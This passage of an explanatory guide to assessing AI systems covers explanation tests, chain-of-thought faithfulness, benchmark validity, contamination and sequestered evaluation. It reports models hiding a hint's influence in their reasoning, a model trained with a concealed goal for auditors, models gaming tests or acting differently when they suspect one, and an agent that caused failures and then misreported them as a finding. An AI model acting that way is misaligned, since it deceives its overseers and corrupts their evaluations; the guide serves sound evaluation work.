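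Many explanation methods give each word or each part of an image a score for how much it mattered. The simplest test is to remove the features with the highest scores:

1. Record the sorter's probability for its label. For one letter, it might be 94% for "urgent".
2. Remove the five words that the explanation ranks highest and run the letter again. The probability might fall to 41%.
3. Restore the letter, remove five random words, and repeat this many times. The average might be 90%.
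4. Do the same for several hundred letters and compare the average falls.

If removing the top-ranked words lowers the probability no more than removing random ones, the explanation hasn't identified what mattered. But letters with missing words look odd, and the sorter may react to the gaps. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining image classifiers on pictures with the supposedly important pixels removed. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Retraining, though, tests a new model instead of the one in use. Repetition can also mislead testers. If a letter mentions eviction three times, removing one mention may change nothing, even though the word decided the label.

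Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced another check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They studied heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests. But some methods produced almost the same picture as before, as a program that only traces edges would.

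Poretschkin and colleagues include the shuffled-label test in their catalogue. If the mole program's heat map still outlines the mole after training on shuffled diagnoses, the map probably shows where the mole is rather than why the program called it a melanoma. The test can only rule methods out, because a heat map that changes when the network changes may still highlight the wrong things.

### When a language model states its reasons

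Many language models also explain themselves by writing out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers usually test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version in which testers take questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

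For example, a model might answer 400 questions correctly, then switch to the hinted answer on 80 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 32 of those 80, the score is 40%. The score excludes the 320 questions on which the model didn't switch, since the hint may not have influenced those answers. Some switches may also happen by chance. If 6% of the 400 answers would change on a rerun without the hint and each question has four options, about eight would switch to the hinted option anyway. *CRoS* reduces this problem by using open-ended questions.

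In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model they rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion and 35.5% when it suggested that the model had already given the hinted answer.

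The rates depend partly on how acknowledgements are classified. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Two suppliers who report rates of 45% and 55% may therefore have equally faithful models but different classification methods. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

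*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a short passage can't list everything that affected an answer and an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. This is a reasonable point about the word "faithful", but it is of limited help to an assessor. If a tenant's surname affected the label, the council needs to know, even if an explanation that omits it is incomplete rather than false.

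Other tests cut the model's reasoning short or remove steps from it to see whether the answer depends on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they carry through to what the model writes next. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The paper finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters, so testers should use tasks as hard as those the model will do in practice.

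*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses real requests from chatbot users, rather than planted hints, to test a model's explanations of its behaviour. It changes a request and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. In some cases the model gave a wrong reason, and in others its reasoning contained nothing that would have let a reader predict what it did. The council could do the same by changing only the surname, postcode or language of a letter. If the label changes and the stated reason doesn't mention the altered detail, the reason is no use for answering a complaint.

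Faithful reasoning isn't evidence that an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across models and data sets. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that automatic measures of faithfulness fail on the questions models get wrong, where a reviewer would most like help.

### Do explanations help people?

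A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. Poretschkin and colleagues require explanations to be tested with people who have similar qualifications to the intended users, since a heat map over blood-test values may help a doctor but mean nothing to the patient. Asking people whether an explanation is clear isn't enough, so researchers also measure whether it helps them predict what the system will do and notice when the system is wrong.

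*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments, with 3,800 participants, on whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some could see how the model calculated the price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely than other participants did. People who saw the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

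Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found something similar with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference could be due to chance.

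Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the mazes were hard, but not when they were easy. The researchers argue that people use an explanation when it makes checking the answer take less effort than doing the task themselves.

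This suggests that the council should have the sorter highlight the most urgent-looking sentence in each letter and let a clerk decide whether the label is right. For a letter labelled "urgent", a clerk who sees "the bailiffs come on Friday" highlighted can confirm the label in seconds. For a letter labelled "routine", highlighting the sentences that support the label would help little, because the sorter may have underrated an urgent one.

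To test this, the council could give two groups of clerks the same letters, some with wrong labels, and show highlights to only one group. If clerks catch half of the wrong labels without highlights, the council would need about 170 judgements of wrong labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. It would need more in practice, because judgements by the same clerk aren't independent.

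### Simple models, later explanations or outcome tests

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that organisations should use models simple enough to read, rather than explain complex ones afterwards. Such an explanation must be wrong at least some of the time, because if it always matched the complex model, the model would be unnecessary. Rudin also denies that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts about each case. A short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose workings are secret.

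London (2019) takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should ask for careful trials of the mole program and not worry much about how it reaches its results.

The two sides disagree partly about facts an organisation can check for itself. Poretschkin and colleagues require a developer who doesn't use an interpretable model to justify that choice. The council could ask its supplier to build an interpretable model, such as one that adds up a fixed weight for each word, and run it through the same tests. If it meets claims (a) to (c), there is little reason to buy something harder to understand. It may well fail, because "I have been evicted" and "I have not been evicted" contain almost the same words.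 Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of facts and weaker for letters and photographs.

Outcome tests are also limited to the conditions that somebody thought to test, and readable models can help to fill that gap. For example, anyone who could read the first Epic sepsis model could have questioned its use of antibiotic orders. But the flat-price experiments are evidence against assuming that people will notice an error just because they can see how a model works. Assurance of the letter sorter should rely mainly on outcome tests, with explanations useful mainly for suggesting what else to test.

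### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a neural network's internal activity to find out how the network works. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect specific information in that activity. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* cites a 2026 study in which probes were better at detecting reasoning biased by a hint than monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

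However, a probe can find information that the model contains but doesn't use. The sorter's internal activity might reveal a letter writer's first language even if this never affects the label. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes. *Two Regimes* describes its own evidence of this sort as weak.

Interpretability has already helped auditors find problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data and succeeded, partly by using interpretability tools. The fourth team failed, with only the access an ordinary customer would have. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the exercise doesn't show how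 much interpretability contributed by itself.

An assessor can therefore use these methods to look for problems, then confirm them with ordinary tests. Nobody can yet certify a large model by inspecting it, and finding no problems is weak evidence that there are none, because the tools may miss some. Most customers can't inspect a rented model because they don't have its weights.

### Confidentiality and security

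Companies give two main reasons for withholding information: commercial secrecy and security. Google told the index team that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reconstruct its methods. It also argued that details of training data could help people poison it. Anthropic gave commercial reasons for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators.

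These reasons are partly valid, but companies can use them to withhold more than they justify. IBM and Writer disclosed their computing power and costs, although they may have less to lose than the companies with the most advanced models. Google and Anthropic published their measures against theft of their models, which Wan and colleagues take as evidence that some disclosure about security is safe. Companies can also disclose information without publishing it. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to inform the organisations that deploy their systems, not the public. Similarly, a company can show an evaluator in confidence what it won't publish. The public then has to trust the evaluator's report, so the report should state which documents the evaluator saw.

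The council has a similar problem with its own explanations. If it shows every tenant which sentence got their letter marked urgent, a claims company can collect these explanations from its clients and learn what to write to get the same label. Withholding the explanations would leave honest tenants with no way to challenge a wrong label. The council could give the explanation only with its reply, which would slow the company down but not stop it. Whoever tests the sorter against attack should therefore assume the attacker has read several hundred explanations.

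## Judging a benchmark report as evidence

Suppose the council asks the sorter's supplier for evidence and gets a published score instead of a trial. In this invented report, the model inside the sorter correctly labelled 94% of the emails in a public benchmark of 2,000 customer-service emails, half of them urgent. A score like this is often the only evidence available, so the council has to decide how far to rely on it. It should check what the test measures before looking at the statistics, because even a precise score is no use if the test measures the wrong ability.

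### Does the test measure what its name says?

Nobody can measure reasoning, or the ability to recognise urgency, as directly as height. Social scientists call such an ability a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct. A typical urgent email in the supplier's benchmark might come from a customer whose parcel is late. Such customers often say they are furious, while a tenant facing eviction may apologise for bothering the council. A model that mostly detects anger could therefore do well on the benchmark's emails and badly on the council's letters.

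*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these papers, 78% defined what their benchmark measured, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from easily available data. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

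A benchmark built from easily available questions can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Calculators are banned, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The review is still good evidence that a buyer shouldn't infer what a benchmark measures from its name.

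There is a statistical check as well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should produce similar patterns of scores (convergent validity) and that the correlations should also separate mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model behind this check is

score = loading × ability + error

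where the loading is how strongly a benchmark depends on the ability. On a standardised scale, two benchmarks of the same ability, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and unrelated errors, should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If both also had a correlation of about 0.7 with a reading test, they would probably be measuring general ability instead of mathematics.

More simply, the council can run a few candidate systems on several hundred of its own letters and see whether the systems that do well on the emails also do well on the letters.

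### Are the items and answers correct?

Benchmarks contain more errors than most readers expect. In τ-bench's simulated airline service desk, 24 of the 50 tasks were faulty. If every fault had caused correct actions to be marked as failures, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. The true ceiling was probably higher, because a faulty task doesn't always change the result. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. When leading models score around 90% on such a test, a gap of a point or two between them may come from the faulty questions.

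Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort other measurements. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team that measured agents' reliability, points out that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the team kept only the verified τ-bench tasks, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

A buyer can check a benchmark for errors by reading some of its items. If 5% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. To find errors faster, the buyer can start with items on which several strong models give the same answer and that answer differs from the answer key.

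The scoring rule can also be wrong. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which marks an answer as correct only if it has the expected form. A sorter that replied "This is urgent" instead of "urgent" could lose marks for its phrasing. The bigger problem for the council is that the supplier reported only accuracy. The model's 120 errors could all be false alarms, or they could all be misses, in which case it missed 12% of the urgent emails.

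### Could the model have seen the items?

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can raise a model's score because it can recall answers it has memorised. Suppose the supplier's model had memorised the correct labels for 60% of the test emails and labelled 85% of the others correctly. Its score would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 94%, but the council should expect 85% on new emails of the same kind.

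Models can train on benchmark items without developers cheating, because language models learn from text gathered across the internet, where people post benchmarks and discuss the answers. Bean and colleagues add that developers gradually adopt whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark, which has a similar effect even if no model trains on the items.

Evaluators have several ways to look for contamination:

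- The developer can search the training data for passages from the benchmark. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't do it.
- The benchmark's makers can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on one of those files. A model that can't may have trained on a copy without the string.
- Outsiders can compare the probability that the model gives to the items in their published order with its probability for shuffled orders. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, showed that a clear preference for the published order is evidence that the model saw the file. This works only if the model returns probabilities, which many rented models don't.
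- Evaluators can write new items of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores.

Writing new test items takes the most work but is the most useful check, because it shows how much the score is inflated. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models did about as well on both sets. If the council wrote 500 new customer emails and the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 85%, the estimated 9-point drop would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The council would then have to check that the new emails weren't simply harder, for example by having people label both sets.

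A report that doesn't mention contamination leaves the question open. A stronger safeguard is to test on items that the developer has never had.

### Were the results selected?

A supplier can test many versions of a system and publish only the best result. The most prominent dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 models with public weights together received less than a third.

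If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that versions do differ in quality, so the winner isn't merely the luckiest. It also said that any company could submit models for private testing, and that the study's largest estimate of the benefit from extra data, a 112% gain, was measured on a separate automated benchmark, not the live leaderboard. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs the large companies to take part.

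Choosing the best of several versions isn't pure luck, as LMArena argues, and new votes after the choice can remove the part of the score that is due to luck. But the chosen version may still differ from the one people get. In April 2025, Meta publicised a Llama 4 model tuned for conversation that ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the company tried and whether the one that earned the score is for sale.

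Selection can also happen within a single version, when evaluators adjust the instructions until the score rises. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (public AI institutes in nine countries and the EU), warns that using the same items for adjustment and for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends looking closely at two to five items, using 70% to 80% for adjustment and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. If the supplier had kept back 500 of its 2,000 emails, about 250 would have been urgent, which is fewer than the 299 needed to support claim (a) even with no misses.

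### Does the report state its uncertainty and settings?

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. In Bean and colleagues' larger and newer review, only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures describe the papers that introduce benchmarks, and companies' own announcements may be better or worse.

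A missing confidence interval is easy to repair if the report gives the number of items. For the supplier's 94%, the interval for emails like these is about 93% to 95%. Missing settings are a more serious problem, because nobody can work them out from the score. For example, evaluators who run each item five times can combine the results in several ways. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of getting any item right on each attempt:

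| How the report counts an item as correct | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 60% |
| At least three of five attempts are right | 68% |
| At least one of five is right ("pass@5") | 99% |
| All five are right | 8% |

These all accurately describe the same system. Pass@5 is appropriate if something can reliably pick out the right attempt, as when a programmer runs five candidate programs and keeps the one that works. The council has no such check and will read each letter once, so the relevant figure is 60%.

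Readers can't infer a model's settings from its name either. The Network explains that companies hosting the same model may store its numbers less precisely or limit how much text it can process, which can materially change its abilities. A report should also state whether the evaluators switched off any safeguards.

### Did the system affect its own test?

The Network lists two ways in which a capable model can change its own result. It may exploit a loophole in the test software and get credit for tasks it didn't do. It may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, so its successes are real but may not recur in ordinary use. Adding test items solves neither problem, because the usual calculations assume that the system treats a test item like any other input.

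Evaluators can reduce the first risk by isolating the test environment and removing internet access where the task doesn't need it. The Network recommends addressing both risks by reading transcripts (the full records of what a model received and did), particularly for failures and odd results. When there are too many to read, another model can scan them, as long as people check its findings on a representative sample.

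Reading transcripts works better for finding exploited loopholes than for finding recognised tests. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and evaluators can count those remarks, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network describes how to measure this unspoken awareness as an open research question. If reviewers read 100 random transcripts and find no remarks about a suspected test, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all transcripts contain one, but not that the model was unaware of being tested in the others.

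A report should say how many transcripts people read and what they found. If an agent passed 70 of 100 tasks but exploited a loophole in six of those passes, the report should give both 70% and 64%. The risk of such exploits is greatest for agents because they can act on the software around them. A sorter that only returns a label has much less opportunity to interfere, and the council can make its test letters harder for the sorter to recognise by mixing them with ordinary post.

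### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Even a benchmark with correct answers and no contamination may not predict how well a system does a particular job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested this. Epoch compared models' places on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, with their performance on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results against the requirements it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

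In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They were also close on the index, at 164 and 166. In November, Hong (2026) reported on their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The successors were again roughly level on the index, but on Epoch's own tasks, which were graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

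This is partly because a single number hides differences between abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee divided the index by subject for the earlier pair. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A buyer who used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have chosen the wrong one.

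Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them. On Epoch's tasks, models did better when the job was clearly defined than when it needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on three benchmarks built from paid work to go with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

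Epoch's comparison is limited because it covers one small organisation's work and the same people set and applied the standard. Another employer might find a different gap or the opposite ranking. Scores from different rounds may not be comparable, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, as it did with a basic chart. A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. The result is still a serious warning for anyone who chooses between two systems by their places on an index, since Epoch could see the gap only by testing the models on its own work.

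### What a better report would contain

Official advice on benchmark reports is recent and voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March but seems not to have published a final version by early December. In November it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much access to a system changes what people can do, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

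The Network's guidance, completed in July, builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators. Taken together, the two documents would have the supplier's report include:

- the purpose of the test, a definition of what it measures, and the aspects it leaves out;
- the reasons for choosing this benchmark, with its known faults and any risk of contamination;
- the details needed for a rerun, including the company that hosted the model and the version of the test code;
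- the number of runs per item, the way they were combined, and the uncertainty;
- every configuration the evaluators tried, and which items they used for tuning;
- full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers, and a comparison of its grades with people's;
- conclusions that go no further than the test supports.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy. They recommend repeated runs, altered conditions and confidence ratings, and want reports to include the worst failures as well as average performance. They also want every claim to specify whether the system will assist a person or act alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough for assisting but far too low for acting alone. They are recommending their own methods, but their finding that reliability improved much less than accuracy supports the recommendation.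 They also argue that evaluators should release transcripts, because accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the wrong charges and refunds in τ-bench.

Reports like this would fix many of the faults above. Readers could see whether the evaluators tuned the system on the final items, how precise the score was and which version produced it. Outsiders could also use the published items and logs to find wrong answers and, in many cases, loopholes that were exploited.

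Better reporting doesn't make a test on customer emails more representative of the council's letters. It also can't reveal contamination that the developer hasn't checked for, or whether a model recognised a test without saying so in its output. A dishonest supplier can follow the reporting format and still leave out its failed attempts. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the council would have to decide for itself what the 94% means for its letters.

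Some of the remedies also conflict, because publishing test items lets outsiders find errors but also means the items can end up in developers' training data. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute to publish as much as possible about methods while withholding sensitive data sets, partly to prevent this contamination. A benchmark's makers could also publish a random sample of the items, so that readers could estimate the error rate while the rest stayed private.

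### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks take little work to run because somebody else has already written and labelled the items. The council's staff would need about 200 hours to find 299 urgent letters, whereas running 2,000 emails through a model takes an afternoon. Benchmarks also allow direct comparisons, since anyone can run the same items on two systems under the same conditions. NIST considers them particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, and the Network recommends them as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review.

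The council could screen eight suppliers' systems by running them on the public emails and rejecting any that does worse than a simple search for words like "eviction" and "urgent". A system that does this badly on short typed emails is unlikely to work well on handwritten letters. The council shouldn't use the same scores to choose between systems at 93% and 95%, because the ranking could easily reverse on its own post. The systems that pass would go on to a trial with real letters.

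The supplier's 94% is therefore a fair reason to trial the sorter, but the council needs different evidence to accept claim (a), that the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters.

| | Typical benchmark report | What claim (a) needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model's name | The whole sorter: model version, instructions, settings and scanning software |
| Measure | Share of items correct | Share of urgent letters labelled routine, with at most 10% false alarms |
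| Items | Public, and possibly in the training data | The council's own letters, which the supplier has never seen |
| Correct answers | Taken from the benchmark | Checked by staff, with an estimate of their error rate |
| Attempts | The best result | One version, fixed beforehand, with every run reported |
| Uncertainty | Often missing | A 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| Pass mark | A rival's score | Under 1%, set before the test |

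## Choosing who evaluates, on what data and with what access

The council still has to decide who will run its trial. If the supplier runs it, the council must hand over its test letters, and nobody outside the company can check how the supplier used them. If council staff run it, the supplier may say they set the sorter up wrongly. Other councils considering the sorter would also like to use the result, and they may trust neither side.

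There are five common arrangements, which differ in what an outsider can reasonably believe after a good result.

| Arrangement | Who picks the test items | Who runs the test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | The developer | The developer | The developer has a test that the system passes |
| Public leaderboard | The benchmark's makers | The makers or the developer | The system does well on items it may have trained on |
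| Test on sequestered data | A neutral body | The same body | This version does well on unseen items of this kind |
| Commissioned test | An outside evaluator, within an agreed scope | The evaluator | Somebody outside the company got this result within that scope |
| Audit with internal access | The auditor | The auditor, using the company's systems and records | The company's claims match its records and practice, as far as the auditor looked |

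The usual complaint about the first arrangement is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury put it in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. But developers know their systems best and can test them every day while building them. It would be worrying to buy from a supplier that left all its testing to outsiders.

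### How a sequestered evaluation works

In a sequestered evaluation, the developer sends its system to whoever holds the test data and never sees the data. If a university did this for letter sorters, it might go as follows:

1. The university collects letters from several councils, and two people label each one. It keeps the letters off the internet.
2. It publishes the task, the input format, the measure, the pass mark and a few sample letters that it won't use in the test.
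3. Each supplier adapts its sorter to the format and sends in the whole program. It can't send a list of answers, because it would need the letters to produce one.
4. The university installs the program on computers with no internet connection and runs the samples. The supplier confirms that the labels match those from its own machines, which prevents most later arguments about the set-up.
5. The university runs the secret letters and publishes the miss rate with its uncertainty. It doesn't publish the letters or the result for each one.

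Anyone who trusts the university can then largely rule out contamination, as well as the supplier picking easy letters or misreporting the score.

The method is harder to use when the sorter relies on a rented model, because the supplier has no copy to send in. The letters then have to go to the model owner's servers. A contract can forbid the owner from keeping them, but the university can't easily check that the owner complies, so it is safer to treat the letters as no longer secret after one test.

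### Face recognition, the mature case

NIST has tested face recognition programs for more than two decades. Developers send compiled programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers against photographs from government files, such as visa applications and police mugshots. The developers don't get the photographs, and NIST doesn't need to know how the programs work.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) reported how well 127 programs from 39 developers could find people in a collection of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The most accurate program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% for the best program in 2014 and 5% in 2010. No developer had the photographs, so memorising them can hardly explain the improvement.

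A year later the same team compared error rates across demographic groups in 189 programs from 99 developers, tested on 18.27 million photographs. Many programs falsely matched two people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white, though the best programs showed much smaller gaps. Few developers could have measured this themselves. False matches are rare, so comparing their rates across groups takes a very large number of photographs, and governments hold most of the large collections.

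These results apply to the programs that developers submitted and to fairly good portraits. A police force that searches with a blurred still from a shop camera is using a different system from the one tested, so the 0.2% figure is of little use for predicting how well its searches will work.

### NIST's new programme

NIST is now extending the method to other kinds of AI through its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. AITE began in July 2026 with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, for models that accept both images and text. Data providers supply a task and a data set that nobody else can access, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

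The roadmap from NIST (2026) has four phases. The programme started with results from a single model, and in the first phase NIST accepts very few further tests and models while it works out its procedures. The second phase adds a small number of both and widens the range of tasks, and the third adds a large number. Growth continues in the fourth phase, with hundreds of tasks as the eventual aim. The timing of the later phases depends on capacity and demand. NIST will publish each model's score on each task with a measure of its uncertainty.

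NIST warns that scores on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, so a good score in genomics would not show that a developer's system can sort the council's letters. To test that, the council would have to offer its own letters as a data set. NIST treats submitted data as controlled information, but a British council would still need a legal basis for sending tenants' letters to an American agency.

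### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check the items in a secret test. Researchers found the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench because anyone could read them. If τ-bench's owners had kept it secret, every agent would have received a misleading score and only the owners could have found out why. The university could let an outside expert inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, or publish each set of letters after retiring it.

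Reported scores also gradually leak information about secret test items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, shows how. For example, a test might report how accurately programs label 1,000 letters as urgent or not urgent, when half are urgent. An attacker submits 100 programs that each give the letters random but fixed labels, so their scores scatter around 50%. The attacker then reverses the labels of every program that scored below 50% and takes the majority vote of all 100 on each letter. The combined program will score about 60% on the test but would score 50% on new letters, because its labels are unrelated to urgency.

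The university can limit how often each supplier submits, round the scores or, as Blum and Hardt propose, report a new score only when it beats the supplier's previous best by a set margin. NIST has made developers wait about four months between submissions to its ongoing one-to-one face test. The leak may be small when nobody tries to exploit it. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign that repeated submissions had distorted the final rankings, but a supplier with a large contract at stake has more reason to exploit the leak.

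### What each level of access can support

A sequestered test needs only black-box access, which means access to the model's inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little for many safety claims. They distinguish it from grey-box access, which includes some of the model's internals, and white-box access, which includes all of them. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers material beyond the model itself, such as documents, training data and internal test results.

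| Access | What evaluators can do | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Error rates, effects of misspelling, agreement between reruns |
| Grey-box | Also read, for example, the probabilities of each possible output | Better evidence that the tested model is the one in use |
| White-box | Calculate gradients, retrain the model, study its internal activity | Resistance to well-informed attackers, absence of some hidden abilities, mathematical proofs |
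| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code and incident records, and question staff | No leakage between training and test data, no unfavourable results left out, procedures followed in practice |

The council can test claims (a) to (c) with black-box access, because they concern what the sorter does with letters. It needs records to check claim (d), that a reviewer can trace every decision. If the supplier adds that the sorter resists attack even by someone who has stolen the model, black-box testing can refute that claim but offers little support for it, because an attacker with the weights can use gradients that the tester can't compute.

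A model may decline to do something dangerous in every black-box test and still be able to do it. Evaluators with white-box access can check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether the ability appears. Anthropic's exercise with a concealed goal is also evidence for deeper access, since only the teams that had it succeeded.

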